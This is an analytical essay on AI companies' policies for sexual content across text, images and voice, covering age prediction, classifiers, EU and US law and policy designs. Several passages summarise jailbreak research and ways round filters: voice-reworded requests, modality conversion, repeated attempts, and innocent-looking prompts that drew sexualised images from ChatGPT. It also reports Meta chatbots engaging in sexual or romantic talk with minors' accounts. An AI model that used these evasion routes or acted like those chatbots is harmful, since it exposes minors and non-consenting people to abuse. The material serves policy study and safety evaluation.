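OpenAI had introduced an eight-member council on well-being and AI only hours before Altman's post. When the company briefed the council in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed the plan, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They expected erotic chats to make some users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and thought minors would get around any age limit. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, said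 OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it would go ahead.

An OpenAI spokesperson described the text-only version as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget. This distinction repeats the law's old preference for writing, but it does not answer either of the council's objections, because people can still become dependent on a text-only chatbot and minors can still read its output. Refusing to generate images and voices makes more sense as a way to avoid other problems, such as sexual deepfakes and cloned voices.

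OpenAI moved the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March. A spokesperson said that other work, including making the model more intelligent and personal, mattered to more users, and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Later that month the company put the feature on indefinite hold, less than a week after it scrapped its video app Sora. TechSpot adds that the vice president of product policy had opposed the feature and that investors were nervous about it while xAI was still in trouble over Grok's undressing of people in images. The Decoder reports that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay. In September, A Crítica noted that ChatGPT still applied its ordinary limits when adults asked for erotica.

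### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction worldwide in January 2026. The system uses signals such as the user's stated age, the age of the account and the times of day the user is active to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor. If it estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies stricter protections. Adults misjudged as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

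At one point the system took minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, according to the Journal's report. OpenAI replied that its predictions met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The 12 percent figure is internal to the company and describes one moment, so the rate may have fallen since. Engadget puts the number of teenagers who use ChatGPT every week at around 100 million. If the system took 12 percent of them for adults, 12 million would have had access to erotic chats. If one in a hundred of those asked for erotica in a given week, that would be 120,000 teenagers.

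The 12 percent figure means little without the share of adults the system mistakes for minors. A prediction system gives each account a score, and the company chooses a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more teenagers but also misclassifies more adults. A company could bring the 12 percent close to zero by treating almost everyone as a minor, but then few adults could use the feature.

The two errors also differ in how long they last. An adult the system mistakes for a teenager has a reason to prove their age, so many of these errors get corrected, but a teenager it mistakes for an adult has no reason to complain, and the error could last until their behaviour changes the score. A company that relies on prediction alone should therefore expect its remaining errors to be mostly teenagers with adult access.

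Altman originally promised erotica for "verified adults", which suggests checking documents or faces instead of predicting age. Requiring this proof only from people who request erotica would replace the age prediction's error rate with the check's. It would also create a record linking some people's identities to their interest in erotica, which many adults would dislike.

Knowing a user's age is useful only if the model then behaves differently. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its rules for model behaviour, including putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encouraging them to rely on people offline. In August 2026 it began introducing a stricter ChatGPT for teenagers and said it would try to enrol young users automatically, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. Seven weeks later, tests by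 Common Sense Media found that the teen version's protections did not work as promised, as Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. A teenager can therefore receive unsuitable replies even when the system has the right age.

### The companies' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The only content it prohibits in every circumstance is sexual content involving minors, real or fictional. The ban applies even when a user supplies the text and asks for changes, although the model may discuss abuse in a factual, non-graphic way. Erotica falls under "sensitive content", a less restricted category that models may produce only in certain contexts, including educational and medical ones.

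The *Model Spec* had applied this limit to text, audio and visual content alike since February 2025, but the adult mode plan would have treated them differently. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

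Anthropic and Google chose stricter rules that also apply regardless of form. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 banned using its Claude models to depict sex acts or hold erotic chats. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app ruled out output that describes or depicts explicit sexual acts, though its wider policy on generative AI allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Both companies' rules would normally prohibit generating the opening scene between two invented adults, whether in text, images or voice.

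xAI is the most permissive of the large developers. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 banned pornographic depictions of real people's likenesses and the sexualisation of children, but did not ban erotica in general. It later added a "Spicy" setting to its image and video generator.

Meta's internal standards differed from what outsiders expected, which made its rules harder to establish. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. It also reported that Meta's chatbots would have sexual conversations in the licensed voices of celebrities, even with accounts registered to minors. Meta then barred those accounts from sexual role-play with its main assistant and sharply limited explicit conversation in the celebrity voices. The second change depended on voice, because a celebrity who had lent a recognisable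 voice could object to how Meta used it.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's chatbot standards, a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, but not to describe sexual acts with them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages about children were mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The standards also suggested answering a request for a topless picture of a famous singer with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Meta's staff had thus worked out how to refuse a sexual picture of a celebrity, while approving conversations with children that most parents would consider far worse.

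The table summarises the companies' rules on sexual content for adults, as published or reported in the years shown. All five companies ban sexual content involving minors.

| Company | Text | Images and video | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025–26) | Erotica only in certain contexts; adult mode would relax this | Same limit, with no relaxation planned | Same limit, with no relaxation planned |
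| Anthropic (2025) | Depictions of sex acts and erotic chats banned | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Google (2025) | Explicit output banned, with some exceptions | Same rule | Same rule |
| xAI (2025–26) | No general ban on erotica | "Spicy" setting; pornographic likenesses of real people banned | "Sexual" tone available |
| Meta (2025) | Explicit content banned, with a reported exception for romantic role-play | Sexual pictures of celebrities refused or deflected | Explicit talk in celebrity voices sharply limited |

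### Checking words, pictures and speech

Companies usually start by training the model to refuse. OpenAI says it trains its models to follow its *Model Spec* and evaluates them against it. During training, the company rewards replies that follow the rules and discourages those that break them. The model learns a tendency to follow the rules, so it may still refuse a request in one wording and accept it in another.

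Training a model to write some erotica is harder than training it to refuse all of it. Refusing only requires recognising sexual content, while writing erotica for adults also requires judging whether the characters are adults and whether they consent. A single sentence in a story can change either fact. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of non-consensual sex and sexual content involving minors.

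Many companies add classifiers, which are separate models that score content for a particular kind of material. If a score passes a cut-off, the system blocks the content or sends it to a person. Text classifiers need little computing power and can process both the user's request and the reply. But most chat products show a reply as the model writes it, so the system must either score an unfinished passage or delay the text until there is enough to score. A classifier may also miss context, since a harmless-looking sentence can continue an explicit scene from twenty messages earlier.

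Image systems have more places to stop a request. The language model can refuse, a text classifier can block the prompt that the model passes to the image generator, and an image classifier can inspect the finished picture. The last check is the most useful because it depends on what the picture shows, not on how the request was worded. It can also run before the user sees anything.

No classifier covers every kind of content equally well. OpenAI's public moderation tool, as updated in September 2024, could detect sexual content in text and images, but its category for sexual content involving minors worked only on text. On 16 November 2026 the company released a separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers the classifier's performance across demographic groups, its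 known limitations and how other companies should fit it into a wider safety system.

Speech is the hardest of the three to check. In August 2024, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o, a model that could take in and produce speech directly. OpenAI said it had restricted erotic and violent speech because it might be more evocative or harmful than the same content in text, but the card gave no measurements to support this. To enforce the restriction, OpenAI transcribed what the user said, ran its existing text classifier over the transcript, and blocked the reply if the classifier found a request for erotic content.

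If a voice is more evocative than text, as OpenAI worried, the difference must lie in tone, pace, breathing and other sounds that a transcript leaves out. A voice assistant could therefore read an ordinary sentence in a plainly sexual manner and pass a check of the transcript. The check could also wrongly flag a nurse who asks about a sexual health problem, since the nurse may use words that a classifier associates with erotica.

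OpenAI did analyse the sound itself to stop the model from imitating users or other people. A classifier compared each spoken reply with a recording of the approved preset voice, and in the company's own tests it caught every meaningful deviation. Detecting an erotic tone is harder because there is no equivalent recording to compare against. A company would need people to label many examples of suggestive and innocent speech, and listeners would disagree about some of them.

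Other voice companies also rely on checking text. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, has let people who share their voices through its library turn on live moderation, which checks the text for prohibited categories before the voice reads it. This works well for a text-to-speech service because the full script exists in advance. In a live conversation, the system produces sound almost as soon as it starts generating a reply, so the user may hear the first words before a check on the reply finishes.

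### From permitted text to forbidden picture

Erotic text can easily be turned into audio. ChatGPT has had a button that reads replies aloud since 2024. OpenAI could disable it for erotic replies, but users could still have a screen reader read them aloud. A ban on erotic voice would therefore limit the quality of the performance more than it would stop people from hearing the words. An expressive voice that answers back might still affect people differently from a flat one that reads a script.

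When a user asks ChatGPT to draw a scene it has just written, the language model writes a description for the image generator. An explicit story can shape that description even if the user's last message contains nothing sexual. A company that allows explicit text but not explicit images therefore can't rely on checking the user's message alone. It can check both the description and the finished picture, and the second check matters more.

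Users can also convert in the other direction, from image to text, by uploading a photo of a colleague and asking for an erotic story about them. A text-only adult mode allows the output because it is text, but the story is about a real person who has not consented. A rule based only on the form of the output would not account for that.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats writing forbidden content backwards, putting it into code or translating it as equivalent to providing it directly. This principle works when the content is forbidden in every form, but it doesn't cover cases where a company allows the words and forbids only the voice or the picture, because the conversion itself is then the violation.

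The *Model Spec* also lets models transform some sensitive material that a user supplies, for example by translating it. If an adult pastes in their own explicit story, a model could translate it under this exception, and someone could argue that reading it aloud is a transformation too. A company with a separate voice rule would have to decide whether the exception covers reading aloud. If it does, the voice rule would apply only to stories the model wrote itself, and users could avoid it by copying one of those stories into a new chat.

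### Do models apply the same rules in every form?

Several research groups have tested whether a model refuses a harmful request regardless of its form. Their tests mostly vary the form of the input and cover many kinds of harm, so they are only indirect evidence about erotic output. But they show whether training in one modality carries over to another.

In tests for the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI found that the model's safety behavior in text carried over well to audio. The company converted text prompts into speech and compared the model's answers to both versions. The model avoided unsafe output 95 percent of the time in text and 93 percent in audio. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81 percent of the time in text and 82 percent in audio. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the figures overstate how often ordinary users would get unsafe replies. OpenAI mostly scored the words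 of the spoken answers, so the close match is weak evidence about the model's tone.

Independent researchers found larger gaps. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024), Shen and colleagues found that the model's voice mode answered 3.3 percent of forbidden questions asked plainly, but 77.8 percent after they reworked the requests for voice. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024), Yang and colleagues found that harmful spoken questions succeeded 69 percent of the time on average against openly available audio models. A company that trains an assistant mainly on typed requests should therefore not assume that it will still refuse determined users who talk to it.

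Pan and colleagues (2025) tested consistency most directly in *Omni-SafetyBench*. They gave ten models 972 harmful requests, each in 24 formats that combined text, images, video and audio in various ways. All ten models accept all these types of input. Each model received one score for safety and another for consistency across formats, both out of 1. Only three models scored above 0.6 on both, and the best reached about 0.8. Some models scored as low as 0.14 in particular formats. Refusals were weakest when a request combined sound and pictures.

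All these tests involved models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But ChatGPT could still produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures in June 2026. Mindgard, a British AI security company, showed the BBC that GPT-5.4, then the model behind ChatGPT, could do so in response to an innocent-looking instruction. Peter Garraghan, who founded Mindgard and teaches at Lancaster University, was particularly concerned that the instruction did not specify what the pictures should show, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

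According to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. The researchers found that further small changes still led to disturbing pictures, and warned that people could use the model to make sexual deepfakes.

The BBC report shows that the failure was possible, but it doesn't give a failure rate. It also shows the limits of checking prompts. If a request contains nothing objectionable, a text classifier has nothing to catch, and the system depends entirely on the image model's training and the check on the finished picture. A company that blocks each reported prompt will keep finding new ones.

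### Which lines can a multimodal system hold?

The most reliable way to keep an AI product from producing erotic images or speech is to build it without image or voice generation, because no prompt can get around that. But OpenAI cannot do this with ChatGPT without removing those features for everyone, so it has to rely on refusals and classifiers, which make mistakes.

A ban on explicit pictures for all users is the next most reliable, because the system can inspect each finished picture and does not need to know anyone's age. But it is hard to enforce across more than 3 billion images a week. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 would be explicit without a filter, and that the filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless pictures. Each week it would let through about 15,000 explicit pictures and block about 30 million harmless ones, roughly a hundred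 for every explicit picture it caught. Loosening the filter would block fewer harmless pictures but let more explicit ones through.

Users can also try again. If a filter misses one explicit picture in a thousand, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has almost a 10 percent chance of getting one. Adding more checks helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because a request that gets past the language model is more likely to get past the prompt check too. Limiting repeated attempts and suspending accounts may therefore help as much as a better classifier.

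Allowing erotic text only for adults is a weaker line, because once a company permits the text, it relies almost entirely on the age check to keep explicit stories from teenagers. At the 12 percent error rate that the Journal reported, about one teenager in eight would be classed as an adult and could use the feature at any time. A ban on explicit pictures protects teenagers equally well whether or not the age check identifies them correctly. The text-only plan therefore protected minors best against the pictures and speech it refused to everyone, and least against the conversations that most worried its advisers.

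A ban on erotic speech is partly enforceable. The system can refuse to speak the words of an explicit scene because it has a transcript of them, and the GPT-4o results suggest that refusals of direct requests can be nearly as reliable in speech as in text. No published error rate shows whether a system can detect an erotic tone when the words are ordinary. A company that forbids erotic speech because of how a voice sounds should measure how well its system detects tone before claiming to enforce the rule.

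The most important rule, the ban on sexual content involving minors, is the same for text, images and voice, but allowing erotica makes it harder to enforce in text. A company that refuses all erotica can treat any explicit scene as a warning sign. One that allows erotica between adults needs its system to estimate characters' ages from a few words of description, and the system will sometimes get them wrong. OpenAI's reported difficulty with this is a better reason for delaying adult mode than its stated wish to work on other features.

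## What would a consistent policy look like?

OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but refuse erotic images and voice, while Anthropic and Google refused erotica in any form. Either approach could be consistent. A consistent policy can treat text, images and voice differently, but it needs a reason for every difference in how it treats two outputs, and the same reason must lead to the same result wherever it applies.

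A policy could follow one of three main designs. A tiered policy gives text the most freedom and images the least. A single rule treats text, images and voice alike. A harm-based policy bases its limits on who could be hurt and how, and considers the form of an output only as evidence of that harm.

### The case for a ladder

A provider always knows whether an output is text, an image or voice, so a rule based on form is easy to apply and explain, and two moderators will seldom disagree about it. Whether a character is an adult, whether a passage is erotic or medical, and whether a face belongs to a real person are matters of judgement, and both people and classifiers get them wrong.

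A tiered policy also sets the tightest limits where a mistake does the most damage, since people can mistake a realistic picture of a real person for a record of something that happened, which is rarely true of a story. A company that is unsure how often its filters fail has good reason to be most careful with pictures, even though most of the pictures it refuses would have hurt nobody.

A ladder also benefits writers. In *Kaplan*, the US Supreme Court accepted that books deserve a preferred place, but still left the seller of an unillustrated book open to prosecution. A ladder turns that preference into a rule, so novelists don't have to rely on prosecutors' restraint. Some members of the 1986 commission wanted a fixed exemption for text for the same reason.

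Lawmakers who regulate some media more strictly than others disagree about how to treat voice. Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* exempts only text, so a pornographic recording needs the same age check as a picture. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only visual depictions, so it restricts neither fake recordings nor stories. The British Act aims to keep pornography from children, who can follow a recording before they can read, while the American Act is about intimate images of real people. How strictly lawmakers treat voice compared with text and images therefore depends on which harm they have in mind.

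Rules that vary by form would also have to cover outputs that mix forms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define text as sequences of characters or numbers that people can read, images as static visual content, audio as a signal that people can hear, and video as a sequence of images with or without sound, including virtual reality. A policy on sexual content would need similar definitions, and some outputs would still fit badly. A screenshot of a permitted story is an image, and a talking avatar combines video, sound and conversation. Applying the strictest rule to every mixture would forbid the screenshot even though the story itself is allowed.

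### The case for a single rule

The California law in *Kaplan* applied to obscene "matter", which meant written material, pictures, films, statues, recordings, any "mechanical, chemical or electrical reproduction", and any other articles or materials. This definition, in force in 1969, would probably cover a generated picture or a synthetic voice without amendment. Laws that list particular forms become outdated faster, as the dispute over phonograph records in *Alpers* showed.

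A single rule also removes the incentive to convert content from one medium to another, because a scene banned as a picture is also banned as a story. Users can predict what the system will refuse, and blind adults can have the same scenes as sighted adults.

Companies that refuse all erotica get these benefits easily. Anthropic and Google can treat any explicit scene as an error, whatever its form, without checking ages or justifying different rules for voices and pictures. This may be sensible for a company whose customers mostly want help with their work, because adults who want erotica can use other services. A legislature that adopted the same rule would remove that option.

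### The case for rules based on harm

American prosecutors have begun to use obscenity law, a neutral law, to protect particular victims. Kinsley found that state obscenity cases since 2015 have increasingly concerned people who made or shared sexual material without someone's consent. In 2021, for example, a North Carolina appeals court upheld the obscenity conviction of a man who had sent friends and acquaintances sexual photographs of himself and his ex-girlfriend after they broke up. The Miller test depends on whether the photographs offended the community, although they hurt the ex-girlfriend most. A harm-based rule would address her lack of consent directly.

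Such a rule needs variables that a company or a court can check. Five of them cover most of the problems with AI-generated sexual content:

- An identifiable real person is someone whom an acquaintance could recognise from the output. A face can identify a person in a picture and a voice can do so in a recording, while a story usually needs a name or several personal details.
- An apparent child is a character whom a reasonable person would take to be under 18, whatever age the user gives.
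- A confirmed adult is a user whose age the provider has established through age assurance, rather than by asking for a date of birth.
- A responsive persona is a character that the system plays in conversation with the user. A finished story has no responsive persona, even if a chatbot wrote it.
- Apparent proof is an output that someone could share as a record of a real event. Realistic pictures and recordings often qualify. Stories rarely do, though invented messages and fake confessions can.

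Whether the output is text, image or voice greatly affects how much it looks like proof that something happened, and somewhat affects how easily it identifies a person. It has no bearing on whether the user is an adult, and sexual content about an apparent child is unacceptable in any of these forms.

The closest existing law is the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added two bans to the AI Act. The first covers AI systems that generate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

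The ban on intimate material lists particular forms, but its scope depends mainly on whether the material is realistic, whether the person is identifiable and whether they consented. Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, material is realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, even if it does not fully match how they really look or sound. The recitals exclude cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, as well as nude material in which nobody is identifiable. The ban therefore does not cover a picture of two invented adults, but it does cover a cloned voice, which the new American and British offences do not cover. The ban's term "similar material" is unlikely to include a written story, because a story does not depict anyone's face, voice or body realistically.

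### Five requests under each design

The table applies the three designs to five requests a user might make to a general assistant. The ladder in the table allows explicit text for any account the system classes as adult, requires proof of age for explicit speech, and refuses explicit pictures to everyone. The single rule allows adults who prove their age to get explicit content in any form, unless it is about real people. The harm-based policy uses the five variables. A company could make any of these designs stricter.

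| Request | Ladder | Single rule | Harm-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit scene between two invented adults | Text: adult accounts. Image: refused. Voice: proof of age. | Text, image and voice: proof of age. | Text, image and voice: proof of age. No uploaded photos or cloned voices. |
| Explicit scene about a named celebrity | Text: adult accounts. Image: refused. Voice: proof of age. | Text, image and voice: refused. | Text: erotica refused, satire and reporting allowed. Image and voice: refused if realistic. |
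| Sexual scene with a character who appears to be a child | Prohibited in every form. | Prohibited in every form. | Prohibited in every form. |
| Sexual health advice | Text: everyone. Image: system may refuse diagrams. Voice: some answers may need proof of age. | Text, image and voice: everyone, if the rule exempts education. | Text, image and voice: everyone. |
| A companion's spoken sexual role-play, or its typed or illustrated version | Text: adult accounts. Image: refused. Voice: proof of age. | Text, image and voice: proof of age. | Text, image and voice: proof of age and limits on the persona. Voice: extra care on shared devices. |

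For the invented adults, the ladder and the harm-based policy differ most over the picture. The harm-based policy allows it because making it hurts nobody, provided the company can stop users from uploading a colleague's photo or closely describing a real person. If the company can't do this reliably, it has a good reason to refuse all explicit pictures, as it would under the ladder. Under the harm-based policy, though, it would have reason to lift the refusal if its safeguards improved.

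Because the ladder depends only on form, an adult who makes the celebrity request can get the explicit story and even a spoken version in a clone of the celebrity's voice. The single rule would block both, but it would also block a parody like Hustler's advertisement about Jerry Falwell, which the Supreme Court protected. The harm-based policy would block realistic pictures and recordings and leave room for satire, but someone would have to decide what counts as satire.

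A user might claim that the celebrity agreed to the scene. Under the EU regulation, the safeguards on a system intended for such material should include a way to collect and demonstrate consent. A general assistant cannot do this, so it should refuse the scene despite the user's claim.

All three designs prohibit sexual content involving minors, including fictional ones, in every medium, even for users who have proved they are adults. Stating that a character is an adult does not exempt content in which the character appears to be a minor. The EU ban takes its definition of abuse material from a 2011 directive that mainly concerns visual material, but a company has no reason to make its own prohibition that narrow. Factual information about abuse and help for survivors are still allowed.

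A policy that treats explicitness as the harm can block sexual health advice. A filter that detects nudity may block an anatomical diagram as well as an erotic drawing, because both may show the same body parts. Under the EU regulation, a medical simulation or a mammogram is lawful if the patient explicitly consents, and a doctor can also use such tools in an emergency if the patient is unable to consent. The ban does not cover a diagram that shows no identifiable person. A harm-based policy can likewise allow a model to answer a fourteen-year-old's question about contraception in text, with a diagram or aloud.

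The ladder treats typed role-play with a companion as its mildest case, but OpenAI's advisers were most worried about conversation, and the month-long trial of ChatGPT found no significant difference between voice and text. The harm-based policy therefore applies the same age check to typed and spoken role-play, and also limits how the persona behaves. For example, the character should not start a sexual scene unasked, should check with the user before becoming much more explicit, and should not pressure a user who wants to leave into staying.

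### Four tests for a difference between modalities

A company or legislature that wants to treat text, images and voice differently can put its rule through four tests:

1. Name the harm. The rule's authors should be able to identify who is hurt and how. That pictures seem cruder than prose is not enough.
2. Show that the modality changes the harm. Sometimes the way a form works is enough evidence, as when a recording reproduces someone's voice. A claim about how willing adults react needs experiments.
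3. Check that conversion does not defeat the rule. Users can always take a story to another company's tool, so the test is whether the same product will give them the forbidden output, or whether the permitted output does the same harm.
4. Count the cost to lawful speech. This includes the harmless outputs that a filter blocks and the people who stay away because they don't want to prove their age.

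The second test demands more than American constitutional law does for obscene material. In *Kaplan*, the US Supreme Court said that legislatures could restrict such material on the basis of "unprovable assumptions", so an obscenity law can fail the test and still be constitutional. It may still be bad policy, however, and the Court's permission does not extend to sexual material that is not obscene.

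Britain's text exemption meets the tests for novels but not for erotic chatbots, because a typed conversation with a sexual character may affect a child at least as much as a picture does. A rule for interactive characters would close that gap and leave most writing exempt.

The American 48-hour removal duty can justifiably cover pictures but not written stories, because extending it to text would let abusers remove their victims' accounts of abuse. But treating cloned voices differently from pictures is inconsistent, since a convincing recording also looks like evidence that something happened.

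OpenAI's plan to refuse erotic speech does worse. The company gave no measurements when it first restricted such speech, so the rule fails the second test. It also fails the third unless OpenAI disables ChatGPT's read-aloud button for erotic text, which would disadvantage people who rely on it. The risk of voice cloning is a better reason for the rule, but OpenAI could address it by using only preset voices. If OpenAI has unpublished evidence that erotic voices cause more dependence than erotic text, the result could change.

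### Labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act deals with deception. In the current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, one duty applies equally to text, images, audio and video, while another differs between them.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to add machine-readable marks to audio, images, video and text so that people can detect that the content came from AI. This duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December. If one system produces an erotic story, a picture and a voice recording, its provider must mark all three. In June, the European Commission described a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for meeting the Article 50 duties.

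The other duty falls on deployers, the people or organisations that use AI professionally. They must tell the public when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, and even then not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A realistic explicit video may therefore need a label, but an erotic story almost never does.

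The AI Act's definition of a deepfake is broader in one respect than "sexual deepfake" as used in arguments about consent. The content must falsely appear authentic and resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events, but the European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist. A photorealistic picture of two invented adults could therefore count as a deepfake under the labelling rules, even though the ban on intimate material does not cover it.

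Content may not count as a deepfake if its foreseeable audience does not expect it to be authentic. Under the guidelines, for example, AI voices for fictional characters in audiobooks are not deepfakes unless they deceive people about who the narrators are. A company would probably not need a deepfake label for an explicit audiobook with plainly synthetic voices, but probably would for a photorealistic explicit picture it posted on social media without explanation. Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently fictional or artistic works, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

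Article 50's lighter treatment of text passes most of the four tests. The harm is deception, and people are more likely to believe an event happened if they see a realistic picture of it than if they read an openly fictional story. Labels place little burden on lawful speech because they remove nothing. The weakness is that content can be converted from one medium to another. If a company publishes the written transcript of a fake recording about a private person's sex life, the text probably needs no label, because it does not concern a matter of public interest. The person would have to rely on defamation or privacy law.

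Labels also do not address consent, which is why the AI Act needs a separate ban on intimate material, with no exception for labelled content. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers under the Act, so its ban on using systems that make this material does not cover someone who makes a deepfake for private use. National criminal law has to cover that person.

Article 50 separately requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's guidelines, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, say to read that exception narrowly. They add that, under consumer law, a seller of a companion app may have to tell customers that it runs on AI before they sign a contract, even if this is obvious. Both duties apply equally to typed and spoken companions.

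### Is harm too hard to judge?

A moderator can apply a ladder in seconds, but judging harm takes longer and leads to more disputes. An image generator may create a face that happens to resemble a real person nobody mentioned. Comparing every face with a database of real people would catch some of these cases, but the company would have to hold biometric data on millions of people who never used its product.

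The EU regulation tests the system instead of every output. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make the forbidden material. A provider also breaks the rule if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification. The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on reports of misuse. Professional users break the rule only if they use a system to make the material on purpose, so an accidental result is not a breach.

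This approach is more workable, but "reasonable and adequate" is much vaguer than "no pictures". AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published while the law was being negotiated, argued that a ban should generally not cover people who do not exist. The organisation, which studies the effects of automated systems, also wanted the ban to apply only to systems without adequate safeguards, and warned about side effects for open-source AI. The final law reflects much of this. It excludes people who are not identifiable, and corrective measures must be reasonable given how a developer releases a system, including as open source.

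Open-source developers cannot change copies of a model that others have already downloaded, whereas someone who runs a chatbot on a website can add a filter the day after a complaint. A simple rule based on medium, such as removing explicit pictures from the training data, may therefore be the best safeguard available to a small open-source developer. A harm-based policy can allow such a shortcut if the developer says which harm it prevents and reviews it when better tools appear.

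The loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. A company that judges harm has to know more about its users and what they are doing. It may need proof of age and may have to examine a conversation to tell whether a character is a real classmate. A company using a ladder can refuse pictures without any of this information.

### Would a single rule suppress books or loosen the rules on pictures?

A single rule would be equally strict for text, images and voice. If it is strict enough for sexual deepfakes, novelists and volunteer archives may face the same checks and penalties as makers of fake nudes, but if it is lenient enough for novels, realistic sexual pictures of real people may circulate as freely as stories. An exception for works of serious artistic value helps, but someone has to decide which works qualify.

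Neutral laws are harsher than the American experience suggests. Federal prosecutors have stopped pursuing adult pornography, but the Miller test still covers it, and the Supreme Court has not heard an obscenity case since 1987. Kinsley points to calls in Congress to enforce the Comstock Act, an 1873 law against mailing obscene material, and to Project 2025, a conservative plan for government that proposes to outlaw pornography. Prosecutors with different priorities could use the existing law against far more books and pictures.

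A single rule for text, images and voice works best where its scope is narrow and nearly everyone agrees how strict it should be. The clearest case is the prohibition on sexual content involving minors, and another is the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. For erotica about invented adults, a single rule makes more sense for a company, which can decline to offer such content, than for a government, which would be restricting every writer.

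### Voice bans and blind users

If a company allows erotic text but bans erotic speech, a blind adult's screen reader will still read the story aloud. The company could prevent this only by hiding the text from screen readers, which would deny blind adults a story that sighted adults may read. In practice, the ban removes the company's own read-aloud button and its more natural voices, leaving blind users with their device's voice.

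Other people also depend on speech. Someone with dyslexia may prefer listening to reading, and someone with limited hand movement may find it much easier to talk to a chatbot than to type. For these adults, a ban on voice can amount to a ban on the content, even though the company officially permits the content.

The burden would be easier to defend if it prevented a serious harm, but reading a permitted story in a neutral preset voice adds very little to the words. A company could let anyone who may read a text also have it read aloud. It could then set limits that address the risks speech does add, such as imitation of a real person or a child overhearing a shared speaker. A company could reasonably introduce a companion that performs the scene in an expressive voice and responds to the listener more slowly than a read-aloud button.

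The other parts of a policy have to work for blind people as well. Disclosures under Article 50 must meet accessibility requirements, and a blind person cannot see a small mark in the corner of a deepfake. The European Commission says that deployers can use visible or audible labels, so a deployer could add a spoken notice to a video. Age checks can also be a barrier, because facial age estimation and photo identification may require the user to line up a camera. A company that requires proof of age for explicit content should offer at least one method that does not depend on sight, such as a check through the user's bank.
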